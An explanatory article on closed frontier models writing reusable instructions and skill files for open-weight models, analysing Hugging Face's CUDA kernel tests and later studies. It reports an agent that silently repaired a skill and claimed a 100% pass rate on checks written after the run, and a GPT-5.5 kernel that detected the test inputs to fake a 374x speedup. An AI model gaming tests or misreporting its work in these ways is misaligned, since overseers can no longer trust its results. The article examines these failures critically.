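# Instructions written by closed frontier models for open-weight models, and what they mean for the spread of AI capabilities

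## What it means for one model to instruct another

Instruction transfer means using text written by one AI language model to improve the performance of another. A strong model, called the teacher, works out how to do a specialised task and writes down the method. A weaker model, called the student, then receives this text along with a task of the same kind, and often does better than it would without the text, despite not being retrained.

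Instruction has the widest consequences when the teacher is a model that only its owner can run and the student is one that anyone can download. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, had Anthropic's Claude write a guide that teaches open models to program graphics processors. Anyone who has such a guide can keep using it without further access to the teacher, so abilities that one company paid to build could reach everyone who runs a downloadable model. The spread of an ability beyond those who first had it is called capability diffusion.

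### Closed and open-weight models

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer can keep these numbers private or publish them. A closed frontier model is one of the strongest models of its time, and its weights stay on its owner's servers. Customers of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models send text to the company and get text back, without receiving the model itself.

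In the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguished open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM are open-weight. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source, and Nvidia's Nemotron falls between the two because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data. Instruction transfer needs only the weights and a computer to run them on, so "open-weight" covers every student model relevant here. Open-weight models usually reach a given test score later than closed models, a delay known as the lag.

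### Context, agents and traces

A model handles text as tokens, which are often whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. At each step it uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and repeats the step. The tokens that enter this computation are the model's context, and the most it can take in at once is its context window. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to a "working memory", in contrast to the text on which the developer trained the model. Anthropic's flagship models accept up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *parametric memory and context* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A conversation can still fill that space because, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains, each message and reply stays in the window. A long set of instructions therefore leaves less room for the work it is meant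 to help with.

A model therefore draws on both the knowledge that training left in its weights and whatever somebody has put in its current context. The context can include a procedure that the model never learned in training.

On its own, a model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that runs its tools and feeds the results back. If the model outputs a command to run a program's tests, the harness runs them and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The model and harness together are called an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests both. This complicates any comparison between teacher and student, since a student in a poorly designed harness may fail for reasons that no instructions can fix.

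A trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent did on a task, including its tool calls and their results. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. For example, a trace may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation. Traces are useful for instruction transfer because a teacher's successful trace contains a working method, including wrong turns, and a student's failed trace shows where the student needed help.

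### Why text changes behaviour when the weights stay fixed

A page of written instructions can change a model's behavior in some of the ways retraining can, and part of the reason is exact and fairly simple. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Inside a block, an attention layer combines the list of numbers that represents the current token with information from the other tokens in the context. A small neural network then multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, W, and processes it further. Adding instructions to the context changes the attention layer's output for the same token.

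Write *a* for that output without the instructions and *a* + δ for the output with them. The network computes W*a* in one case and W(*a* + δ) in the other. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a particular small change to the weights has the same effect as the instructions:

ΔW = (Wδ)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Multiplying ΔW by *a* cancels the denominator and leaves Wδ, so (W + ΔW)*a* = W*a* + Wδ = W(*a* + δ). For example, let W be 2, *a* be 3 and δ be 2. With the instructions, the network computes 2 × (3 + 2) = 10. The patch is (2 × 2) × 3 / 9, or 4/3, so the patched weight without the instructions also gives (2 + 4/3) × 3 = 10. Real blocks also carry each token's numbers around the attention layer, which requires a second, similar correction.

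The proof covered an older, simpler block design. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended it to current designs and tested it on small versions of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. The researchers removed the prompt, patched the weights, and got the same tokens that the unpatched model produced with the prompt. They had to compute a new patch for every token. The effect of a text is thus like a very brief retraining that lasts only while the text is present.

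Dherin and colleagues present the patch as a mathematical equivalence, and a computer running a model never calculates it. They describe the mechanisms by which models learn from context as still largely unknown. Goldwaser and colleagues list several complementary accounts: that the model performs a kind of Bayesian updating on the prompt, that its computation resembles steps of gradient descent (the procedure used in training), or that specialised attention components find and copy patterns. The equivalence also holds for any text and any weights, even the random weights a model has before training, so it cannot explain why some instructions work better than others. It does show why an instruction's effect depends on the model as much as on the text. W, *a* and δ all differ from model to model, so the same sentence amounts to a different patch in each, and a guide that suits the model that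 wrote it may do little for another.

### The skill file

In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a file format for the kind of instructions people had long pasted into prompts. Its engineers had found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, handled general work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that real business tasks need. They addressed this with skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent opens when a task calls for them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee.

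The folder must contain a file called SKILL.md. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the file begins with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The description should state what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

Skills load in three stages. At the start of a session, the harness puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the context, which takes about 100 tokens per skill. If a task seems to match a description, the model opens the full SKILL.md, which Agent Skills recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the remaining files only as it needs them. Fifty skills therefore take up about 5,000 tokens at the start, while loading all fifty SKILL.md files could take up 250,000. In Anthropic's example, a skill for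 PDF documents, the main file covers common operations and refers to a second file about filling in forms, which Claude reads only when there is a form to fill in. A bundled Python script extracts the form's fields, and neither the script nor the PDF has to enter the context.

A model never sees a skill's instructions if it does not connect the task with the skill's description. Agent Skills gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description, because it lacks the specific words that would help an agent recognise a relevant task. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, the opening list of skills may fill roughly 2% of the context window. When there are too many skills, Codex shortens the descriptions and may then leave some skills out. Users of Codex can avoid the problem by naming the skill they want.

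The format spread quickly, in part because other companies' software needs little to support it. A skill is only a folder of text and optional scripts, and Willison (2026), a software developer who has blogged about the format since its launch, observed that any tool able to read files should be able to use one. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025, and OpenAI added skills to the Codex documentation within two days. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), which announced the standard's transfer to a body under the Linux Foundation in October, reported more than 70 agent platforms using it, 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. The format's popularity also led to abuse. In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign that planted nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace to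 steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

Skill files are well suited to passing instructions from one model to another. A model can write them, and Anthropic advises users to have Claude record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill as it works. The format also doesn't restrict a file to the model that wrote it, so a file written by a closed model will load in a harness that runs an open-weight one.

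The instructions usually describe a method. Jiang and colleagues call skills procedural memory, meaning knowledge of how to act. They distinguish skills from tools, which perform a single operation; plans, which serve one occasion; and stores of past observations. Their formal definition requires four parts: a condition for when the skill applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which other programs can call it. In a SKILL.md file, the description serves as the first part and the body as the second. The format has no field for a stopping condition, so a skill has one only if its author includes it in the text.

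### Neighbouring techniques

Several other methods use a strong model to get better results from a weak one, and evidence for them is easily mistaken for evidence about instruction transfer. In the best known, weight distillation, developers train the student's parameters on the teacher's outputs, which produces a new model. Instruction transfer instead produces a document that a person can read, correct and give to a different student.

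Prompt distillation is less similar to instruction transfer than it sounds. Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation* describes the procedure. A teacher model receives a long, detailed prompt P with each of many queries q, and produces a response r to each. The developer then removes P and trains the student on the pairs (q, r) until it answers as though the prompt were there. In the company's example, the same Qwen model is both teacher and student, and the task is to label the language of a text with one of thirteen codes. Training permanently changes the student's weights, so the student no longer needs the instructions. In instruction transfer, the instructions stay in the context, and the student loses the benefit as soon as they are removed.

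Retrieved documents and solved examples work through the student's context, as a teacher's instructions do, but they may come from other sources. A search system might fetch a manual that people wrote for other people, or a developer might paste in a few questions with their correct answers. This is instruction transfer only if the teacher wrote the manual or solved the examples. An experiment that compares a student given the teacher's text with a student given no text cannot separate the teacher's contribution from the benefit of having any relevant text, since an ordinary manual might have helped just as much.

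In routing, software sends easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. The combined system scores well, but the cheap model is no more capable than before. The strong model's owner must also remain willing to serve every hard query.

Live advice also makes the student dependent on a stronger model, which looks at each query and writes guidance for that query alone. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a static prompt, a single text that has to serve every instance of a task. Live advice can fit the case better, but it can also contain a good part of the answer, so a student's success with it is weak evidence of what the student could do with only a general guide. Asawa and colleagues also reversed the roles by training a small open-weight model to advise closed ones, and its advice raised GPT-5's accuracy on a tax-filing benchmark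 from 31.2% to 53.6%.

### Lift and gap closed

Two numbers express how much a set of instructions helped. Lift is the student's score with the instructions minus its score without them, in percentage points. Gap closed compares the lift with the distance there was to cover:

gap closed = (guided student − unaided student) / (teacher − unaided student)

In a hypothetical test, the student passes 40% of the tasks alone and 70% with the teacher's instructions, while the teacher passes 80% alone. The lift is 30 points, which closes 75% of the original 40-point gap. The execution gap is the difference in score between a strong and a weak model given the same instructions. If the teacher scores 85% with its own instructions, the execution gap is 15 points, and better access to the instructions would not remove it. These comparisons assume that the harness stays the same, since changing it can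 also change a score.

Gap closed is the more telling number when the gap is wide, and close to useless when it is narrow. Suppose that a second, stronger student scores 76% alone and 79% with the instructions, against the same teacher at 80%. The lift is only 3 points, yet the gap closed is again 75%. The two results respond very differently if the guided student happens to pass slightly fewer or slightly more tasks:

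| Unaided student | Teacher | Guided score 2 points lower | Guided score as measured | Guided score 2 points higher |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| 40 | 80 | 70% closed | 75% closed | 80% closed |
| 76 | 80 | 25% closed | 75% closed | 125% closed |

Shifts of this size are routine. On a test of 100 tasks, a model with a true pass rate of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, which is as large as the second student's entire gap. The teacher's score is uncertain too. If the teacher scored 76%, the denominator would be zero and the measure undefined, and a slightly lower score would make it negative. Anthropic recommends several trials of each task because an agent's results vary from run to run. Repeated trials reduce the noise from that variation, but not the noise from having only 100 tasks. The lift, by contrast, changes by only 2 points when the guided score is off by 2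 points, however close the two models are.

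## A first public test: Claude writes a guide to GPU code for open models

On 28 January 2026, Ben Burtenshaw and three colleagues at Hugging Face published *We got Claude to teach open models how to write CUDA kernels!*, an early test of transferring instructions from a closed model to open-weight ones. Its numbers are hard to interpret because it is half experiment and half tutorial for a new tool called upskill.

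CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors (GPUs). A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and a GPU runs an AI model as a long series of kernels. *Your Coding Agent Should Do AI System Engineering* (Burtenshaw, 2026), a conference talk, explains why fast kernels are hard to write. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, can do roughly a quadrillion operations a second but reads only about three terabytes a second from memory. It could do over 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it often waits for data. A good kernel does as much work as possible on each piece of data before sending it back, and how to do that varies between chip generations. The kernel must also be compatible with the user's versions of CUDA and of PyTorch, the library in which most AI models are written.

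### From a working session to a skill file

The teacher, Claude Opus 4.5, built a kernel in Claude Code while the authors gave instructions, checked its work and added links to documentation. They write that the agent succeeded "but not without some help", so people supplied part of the method in the trace.

They then exported the trace so that a model could turn it into a skill. A user can ask for the skill in the same session, hand the trace to Anthropic's skill for writing skills, or run upskill. Upskill also writes test cases, runs a model on them with and without the skill, and revises the skill when the model fails.

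The skill file in the post is about 520 tokens long. Most of it concerns kernel-builder, Hugging Face's tool for packaging kernels so others can download them. The file shows how to lay out a project, with the CUDA source in one folder and the bindings, which let PyTorch call the kernel, in another. It also includes a sample build.toml, kernel-builder's configuration file, with the setting that selects the H100.

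Hugging Face gives three examples of the knowledge in the skill. The H100 has "compute capability" 9.0, which is Nvidia's version number for a chip's features. Shared memory, a small, fast store on the chip, should be aligned to 128 bytes. Asynchronous memory copies need a compiler target of at least 900. An expert would look up such facts rather than work them out, and a model that has never seen kernel-builder cannot deduce its folder layout. A short text can plausibly help with such knowledge, but 520 tokens leave little room to explain how to make a kernel fast, which is harder.

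### What the models did with it

The authors first tested the skill on Opus itself, which scored the same with and without it. They concluded that the skill had captured the task, but that does not follow, because an empty file would also have left the score unchanged.

They then gave the skill to other models. The table combines the results in the post with those that Burtenshaw reported in the talk.

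| Model | Weights | Accuracy with the skill | Tokens used with the skill |
| - | - | - | - |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | open | 85%, up from 40% | not given |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | open | higher | fewer |
| gpt-oss | open | slightly lower | about the same |
| Claude Haiku | closed | slightly higher | fewer |
| Claude Sonnet | closed | 95%, up from 60% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | no clear gain | more |

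The GLM result attracts the most attention because that model ran on a local server, compressed to about four bits per weight. The guide raised its score by 45 points. The run includes no score for the teacher, so it is unknown how much of the gap between the two models the guide closed.

Kimi improved on both measures, possibly because a model that knows the folder layout generates less text trying to work it out. The post advises against using the skill with Opus 4.5, since it would use more tokens for no clear benefit. It also reports that an earlier, simpler skill based on existing documentation helped some models and made others worse. That skill could have served as a control for testing whether Claude's guide works better than an ordinary manual, but the post does not compare the two directly.

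### Sample output or measurement?

Several of the outputs in the post do not match the commands above them. The GLM command evaluates an existing skill in a folder called my-skill, but the output below it shows Sonnet generating a new skill and saving it to a different folder. Another command compares Haiku with Kimi, but its output lists Haiku and Sonnet, followed by a table with Sonnet's results under Kimi's name. The post describes Opus as the model that writes skills by default, but the output lists Sonnet as the writer of the 520-token file.

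The same figures appear in the tool's documentation. *UPskill*, the README for the code, illustrates the comparison command with a placeholder skill. Haiku passes four of five runs with 1,250 tokens, and Sonnet passes all five with 1,890. The kernel post has the same numbers, including the average of 2.8 checks passed out of 3, for a different skill and with Kimi in place of Sonnet. Two real experiments would almost never match this closely, so at least one of the tables is a mock-up.

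Tutorials often contain illustrative output, and the output here is probably illustrative too. The rise from 40% to 85% appears in the same format and has the same kind of mismatch, so it is weak evidence that any model improved by 45 points. The less exact findings in the charts and the talk are more credible because they include results unfavorable to the tool, such as the decline of gpt-oss and the extra tokens Opus used.

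If the percentages are real and each is a share of equally weighted checks, getting both 40% and 85% requires at least 20 checks, but the only test set whose size the post gives has three. With 20 checks, a rise from 8 passes to 17 would be hard to attribute to chance. Chance could more easily explain the difference between Haiku and Kimi, because a model with a true pass rate of 80% would pass all five of its runs about a third of the time.

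Upskill runs each test once unless the user asks for more. In the later version that the README describes, asking for repeated runs or for several models switches off the run without the skill, so a single command cannot both repeat tests and measure lift. One reader who tried the evaluation soon after publication found that the harness sometimes failed to open the skill file. When that happens, the guided run is just a second unguided one, and the measured lift will be too low. The reader also found that a confusing option made it easy to test the wrong model. Typing "-m haiku" once produced a haiku instead of selecting the Haiku model.

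### The same model writes the guide and the test

Even with flawless outputs and many runs, the design would favour the guided student. In one of the post's two sample test cases, the student must write a build.toml for the H100, and it passes if its answer contains the string "9.0". In the other, it must write a basic kernel template, and it passes if the answer contains "cuda_runtime.h", the name of a standard CUDA file. The guide's sample build.toml contains "9.0", so a student can pass the first test by copying that line, whatever else it writes.

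The check can also accept a bad answer. In January the guide put the H100 setting in a general section of build.toml. Two weeks later, Hugging Face's own example put it under each kernel and gave it a different name. A student that follows either layout passes the check, even if kernel-builder accepts only one of them.

By default, the model that writes the skill also writes the tests. In the January version, one of the authors told a reader, the code for generating tests specified Opus. This creates two problems that more test cases would not solve. If the teacher is wrong about something, the error goes into both the guide and the expected answer, so a student that repeats the error passes and one that answers correctly fails. The tests are also likely to cover the same material as the guide, because the same model chose both. The lift then measures how well a student can find information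 in a short text, and is weak evidence of whether the text is enough to do the job.

A third problem is that Upskill rewrites the skill in response to failed tests, then reports the score on those same tests. *OpenSkill* (2026) describes a system that also refines skills against tests it generates, and warns that this may reward skills that overfit the tests. To limit this risk, the system ties each test to a fact that can be verified independently.

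*AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) describes an extreme case of a model grading its own work. An agent ran a skill, hit a missing configuration entry, repaired the skill without reporting a failure, and ran it again. It then reported a 100% pass rate on checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. The paper's remedy is to write the checks before the run, have a separate agent grade the run, and fail any check that passes only because of a repair. Upskill avoids self-grading by using string matching, so no model decides whether "9.0" is present, but it has a weakness in who writes the checks.

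Users can give upskill their own tests, which is the simplest way around the problem. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) recommends something similar. Its system can draft four test cases from a skill file to get a developer started, but it also accepts the developer's own tasks and grading. It runs the agent with and without the skill in otherwise identical conditions.

Kernels allow a stricter method because measured speed can replace the teacher's opinion. *KLineage* (2026) starts with kernels written by experts and removes their optimisations one at a time. It turns the reverse of each removal into a skill, and keeps the skill only if an agent with no other guidance can use it to restore the lost speed.

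### What counts as a working kernel

A kernel works if it compiles, computes the right answer, and runs faster than the code it replaces. *KernelBench* (2025), the standard benchmark for this task, gives a model a PyTorch program to rewrite with custom CUDA code. It compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs, then times both. The January tests don't check compilation, correctness, or speed, and a student can pass the samples in the post without running a kernel. As the article that accompanies Burtenshaw's talk notes, the comparison does not prove that every generated kernel passed tests on a GPU.

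Even a test with five random inputs can miss a shortcut. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The benchmark drew its inputs from between 0 and 1, so the correct output always equalled the input. GPT-5.5's kernel detected the shape of the test data and returned it unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues added inputs that were larger, smaller and negative. They also switched on a fast mode for matrix multiplication in the PyTorch version, which any user can do with one line of code. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times.

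The same study tested Kimi K2.6, an open-weight successor to the Kimi model in the January experiment, without any guide:

| Model | Correct kernels | Speed relative to PyTorch |
| - | - | - |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47 |

Each model had five attempts at every problem. By mid-2026, then, an unaided open model could write correct kernels about as often as a recent Claude, so a guide could do little to improve correctness. All the models fell short on speed. But the benchmark doesn't require setting up a kernel-builder project, which is mostly what the January guide covers, so a student model might still need the guide for that.

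Hugging Face's own standard is much higher than the January tests. *Writing custom kernels with code agents*, part of its documentation, calls for a full project with bindings and benchmarks, and warns that agents sometimes write a kernel but never connect it to the model. In its *🤗 Kernels* (2026), a kernel must build successfully and then beat a baseline on the target hardware.

Hugging Face's follow-up, *Custom Kernels for All from Codex and Claude* (13 February 2026), came closer to that standard. Agents used an expanded skill with scripts and optimisation guides to build complete kernels, which the authors timed on an H100. For RMSNorm, an operation that rescales a model's numbers between steps, the new kernels averaged 1.88 times the speed of PyTorch in the video generator LTX-Video and 1.94 times in the language model Qwen3-8B.

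The gain was much smaller in a complete run. Generating a video took 2.70 seconds instead of 2.87, about 6% less. Hugging Face attributes this to RMSNorm, which it puts at about 5% of the total compute, but making 5% of the running time 1.88 times faster would save only 2.3%, and removing it altogether would save 5%. RMSNorm may take up a larger share of the running time than of the compute, or the three other kernels the agent built for the same program may have contributed. PyTorch's built-in compiler, with no custom kernels, cut the time to 2.14 seconds.

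These kernels at least ran, but the agents in the February post were Claude and Codex rather than open models, and there was no run without the skill, so the post doesn't measure lift. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that won a contest with 245 submissions, which the organisers judged on correctness and speed on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The agent worked without human steering and had a library of GPU skills, but the team also used closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Neither Hugging Face's posts nor the contest entry reports an open-weight model writing a faster kernel because of a closed model's guide.

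### "Will definitely work on stronger ones"

After the GLM result, the January post claims that skills that work on weaker models "will definitely work on stronger ones". In the same post, however, the skill gave Opus 4.5, which is stronger than GLM-4.7-Flash, no clear gain in accuracy and increased its token use.

The claim is true if "work" means only that a stronger model can follow the instructions without getting worse answers, which is consistent with the Opus result. But someone deciding whether to install a skill needs to know whether it helps, and in that sense the claim is false. A strong model may already know what is in the guide, and it has less room to improve. A student that scores 60% alone can gain at most 40 points, while one that scores 95% can gain at most 5. Reading and following unneeded instructions still uses tokens.

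The advice given in January, to test each model with and without the skill before using it, was sounder than the prediction made then.

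## Which abilities can be passed on in words

Most of the GPU guide that Claude wrote for open models consists of facts they can copy. Making a kernel fast depends on other abilities, and text may convey some of them better than others.

This section separates four kinds of ability. Factual knowledge is information the student could look up. A procedure is a series of steps for solving a type of problem. A habit is something the student can already do but often skips, such as checking its work. Raw ability is being able to carry out steps without error, as in a long calculation. In experiments since 2023, written instructions have conveyed facts, procedures and habits under certain conditions. Long calculation has improved mainly when the teacher wrote a program for the student to use.

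### Early experiments, 2023 and 2024

Strong models have been used to write reusable instructions for weaker ones since at least 2023. *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Crispino, Montgomery et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 the name of a dataset, a few of its questions without answers, and access to web pages about it. GPT-4 wrote one set of step-by-step instructions, which weaker models then used for every question in the dataset. Over 29 datasets, the open-weight Llama-2-70b-chat gained 23.2 points on average with these instructions and beat the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, working without them, by 10.2 points.

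Much of the improvement came from getting the student models to reason. Across three student models, GPT-4's instructions beat a bare prompt by 17.8 points, but beat the generic prompt "Let's think step by step" by only 6.5. That 6.5-point gain does seem to depend on what GPT-4 wrote. On an arithmetic test, Llama scored 73.2% with the generic prompt, 71.6% when it also received the raw information about the dataset, and 79.5% with GPT-4's instructions.

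In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the teacher wrote code instead of advice. GPT-4 saw three solved examples of a task, wrote a Python function to solve them, and tested it on three more. It then packaged the function with examples of how to turn a question into a function call. GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to write the call for each new question, and a computer ran the function. On problems that require finding a number from its remainders after several divisions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 also scored 0% when it answered directly, so the teacher passed on a calculation that it could not do without running code.

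GPT-4's written reasoning helped GPT-3.5 Turbo much less than the function GPT-4 wrote. On puzzles about ordering five objects from clues, Cai and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 36.8% when given GPT-4's reasoning for sample problems, 66.4% when given reasoning written by people, and 79.7% when given GPT-4's function.

In *TPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo used them on practice questions, and GPT-4 derived general principles from GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes. With this method, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97.5% on Navigate, a test of whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point, compared with 81.5% with ordinary worked examples. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it improved only from 74.5% to 75.4%, although GPT-4 could solve about 97% of them. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to varied errors caused by missing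 factual knowledge, which a short list of principles could not cover.

Adding just the list of principles to the prompt raised the Navigate score by only 2 points. Most of the gain came when GPT-4 used the list to revise its instructions and to choose the most instructive problems the student had gotten wrong, which it then solved correctly as examples.

### Artifact Distillation

The most informative recent experiment uses a closed teacher, an open-weight student and several kinds of task. In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) gave 77 training problems to Claude Opus 4.5. Opus solved each one and wrote one or more entries, called artifacts, for a weaker model that would face different problems of the same type. The researchers told Opus to leave out names, values and solutions specific to the problem. If Opus got the answer wrong, they showed it the correct one, and it replaced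 its entries with new ones.

Each entry has an identifier, a trigger that describes when it applies, and content in whatever form Opus chose. The student uses the entries in two calls. In the first, it receives a new problem and the list of triggers, and returns the identifiers of the entries it selects, or "NONE". In the second, it receives the problem with the full content of the selected entries, and answers. Skill files load in a similar way.

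The four tasks come from LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly retires old questions. Ozdayi and Wadhwa chose tasks on which Opus clearly beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5:

- Table matching: find which columns of two tables correspond when one table's column names are meaningless codes.
- Spatial puzzles: count the pieces or shapes that result from cutting or arranging solids.
- Word grouping: sort 12 to 16 words into hidden groups of four.
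- Competition maths.

They ran each model five times on 119 new problems. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with entries | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen3.5-27B with entries | Opus 4.5 alone |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Table matching | 0.498 | 0.675 | 0.408 | 0.671 | 0.797 |
| Spatial puzzles | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.820 |
| Word grouping | 0.676 | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
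| Competition maths | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.860 | 0.882 | 0.945 |
| All problems | 0.580 | 0.651 | 0.730 | 0.800 | 0.869 |

Haiku closed 59% of its gap with Opus on table matching and 52% on spatial puzzles. On the puzzles, it also beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone, and cost less. It gained nothing on the other two tasks.

Qwen3.5-27B, the open-weight student, closed half of its overall gap with Opus, but almost all of its gain came from table matching. It already outscored its teacher on spatial puzzles. The overall gain is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin, and it comes from one open-weight model on one benchmark. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and a student that reasoned for longer might have found some of the missing steps by itself.

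### Recurrence and novelty

A large gap between teacher and student did not guarantee that the entries would help. Haiku trailed Opus by about the same margin on word grouping and spatial puzzles, and by the widest margin on competition maths. Ozdayi and Wadhwa explain the results by saying that an entry must apply to many problems (recurrence) and supply a step that the student would otherwise miss (novelty).

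In one of the spatial training problems, a regular heptagon with corners A to G is cut along the lines AC, AE and BG, and the solver must count the four-sided pieces. The line BG crosses AC at a point P and AE at a point Q. The cuts leave four triangles, the five-sided piece PCDEQ and the four-sided piece QEFG, so the answer is one. A solver who misses the step of counting P and Q as corners would take both larger pieces for triangles and answer zero.

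One of the entries Haiku chose most often was an instruction to trace each piece's boundary and include the points where cuts cross. This advice applies to almost any cutting puzzle, and Haiku often didn't follow it unprompted. With the entries, the share of its answers that traced boundaries rose from 23% to 46%.

Table matching also met both conditions. In one training problem, a column named "label" contains the values "spam" and "ham", and the solver must find the column with the same values in a table whose headings are codes. Opus wrote an entry that recommends comparing the values, starting with columns that have few distinct ones. Without the entries, Haiku proposed an average of 2.2 matches per problem, while the correct answers averaged 3.2. With them, it proposed 3.2, and a larger share were right.

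The word-grouping entries failed because they gave Haiku little new advice. The entry Haiku chose most often advised checking whether several words combine with the same hidden word, as "bath", "powder", "rest" and "throne" do with "room". But 87% of Haiku's unaided answers already included such a check. The entries also made Haiku look for second meanings more often, in 21% of answers instead of 6%, but its accuracy did not improve.

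Written instructions failed for competition maths because the same techniques seldom recur across problems. One entry suggested placing a side of a triangle on the x-axis when the problem involves the circle through its corners, which is useful but rarely needed. Haiku answered "NONE" in 75% of its runs because so few entries fitted.

Ozdayi and Wadhwa derived the two conditions from these four tasks after the fact and have not yet used them to predict results on new ones. The conditions do fit the earlier experiments. GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes on school maths did not meet the recurrence condition because they were too varied for a list of principles to cover. Novelty depends on the student model, which may be why the spatial entries helped Haiku but not Qwen.

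The wording of an instruction seems to matter less than its content. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) reports tests on logic and maths problems in which researchers paraphrased or renamed skills. The skills' effect on accuracy stayed largely the same, so it came mostly from the procedures they contained. Whether a procedure helped or did harm depended on how well the model carried it out.

### Useful repetition

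A teacher that writes entries one problem at a time will repeat itself. Ozdayi and Wadhwa had Opus review the whole collection and remove duplicate, trivial, overly specific or overly vague entries. Opus rejected 74 of the 243 entries, 58 of them as duplicates.

The shorter collection was worse for Haiku, whose overall gain fell from 7.1 points to 3.9. On table matching, Opus had removed three of the four entries that Haiku chose most, because all four advised comparing the columns' values. Haiku had been reading that advice about four times per problem, and now read it about once. In place of the removed entries, it chose entries that contradicted each other. One recommended counting exact matches between columns, while others warned that matching columns might share no values. Haiku chose contradictory entries like these in 92% of runs, up from 31%.

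On spatial puzzles, Opus usually kept the shorter of two similar entries, so it tended to discard those with examples. This may have hurt Haiku for the same reason that GPT-3.5 Turbo gained little from principles without examples, although the drop in the spatial score, taken by itself, could be chance. Qwen did slightly better with the shorter collection, scoring 0.818 overall, so the right amount of repetition varies between student models.

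### Facts and conventions

Some of the largest reported gains come from text that describes the conventions of a particular dataset or organisation. In *Prompt-Level Distillation*, Badhe and Shah (2026) used two closed Google models as the teacher. Gemini 3 Flash was given thousands of training examples with their correct labels, explained each label, and turned the explanation into a general rule. Software grouped similar rules and discarded the outliers, and Gemini 3 Pro merged each group into one instruction. Gemini 3 Pro then revised the instructions based on the examples the student still got wrong. The student received all the instructions with every question.

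One student was Gemma-3 4B, a small open-weight model. Scores for the first two tasks are F1 averaged over the possible labels, and the score for the third is accuracy.

| Task | Gemma-3 4B alone | Gemma-3 4B with rules | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
| - | - | - | - |
| StereoSet: choose a sentence's topic from four | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Contract-NLI: judge claims about contracts | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
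| LogiQA: answer questions from logic exams | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the first two tasks, the student has to learn how each dataset's creators use their labels. Under the StereoSet instructions, a job title counts as "profession" and a nationality as "race". In Contract-NLI, a contract may require a company to return documents "upon request". Under the instructions, such a clause doesn't contradict the claim that the company may keep copies, unless the contract also uses stronger words such as "shall not retain". This rule is a convention, and a careful reader could reasonably disagree with it.

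This explains how Gemma could beat its teacher on contracts. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the rules with access to the correct labels, so they contained information from over 7,000 labelled examples that neither model had when working alone. Gemini itself improved from 0.77 to 0.86 when given the rules.

LogiQA is a better test of reasoning, since each question has its own argument to work out. Gemma gained 3 points there, but this may be noise, because each of its scores has a standard error of almost 2 points on the 651 test questions. A second open-weight student, Mistral Small 3.1, did not improve. All three tasks ask the student to choose from a few given answers. The results are good evidence that a small model can apply written conventions, but little evidence that it can acquire a stronger model's reasoning. Badhe and Shah expect the method to struggle with complex arithmetic and symbolic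 proofs.

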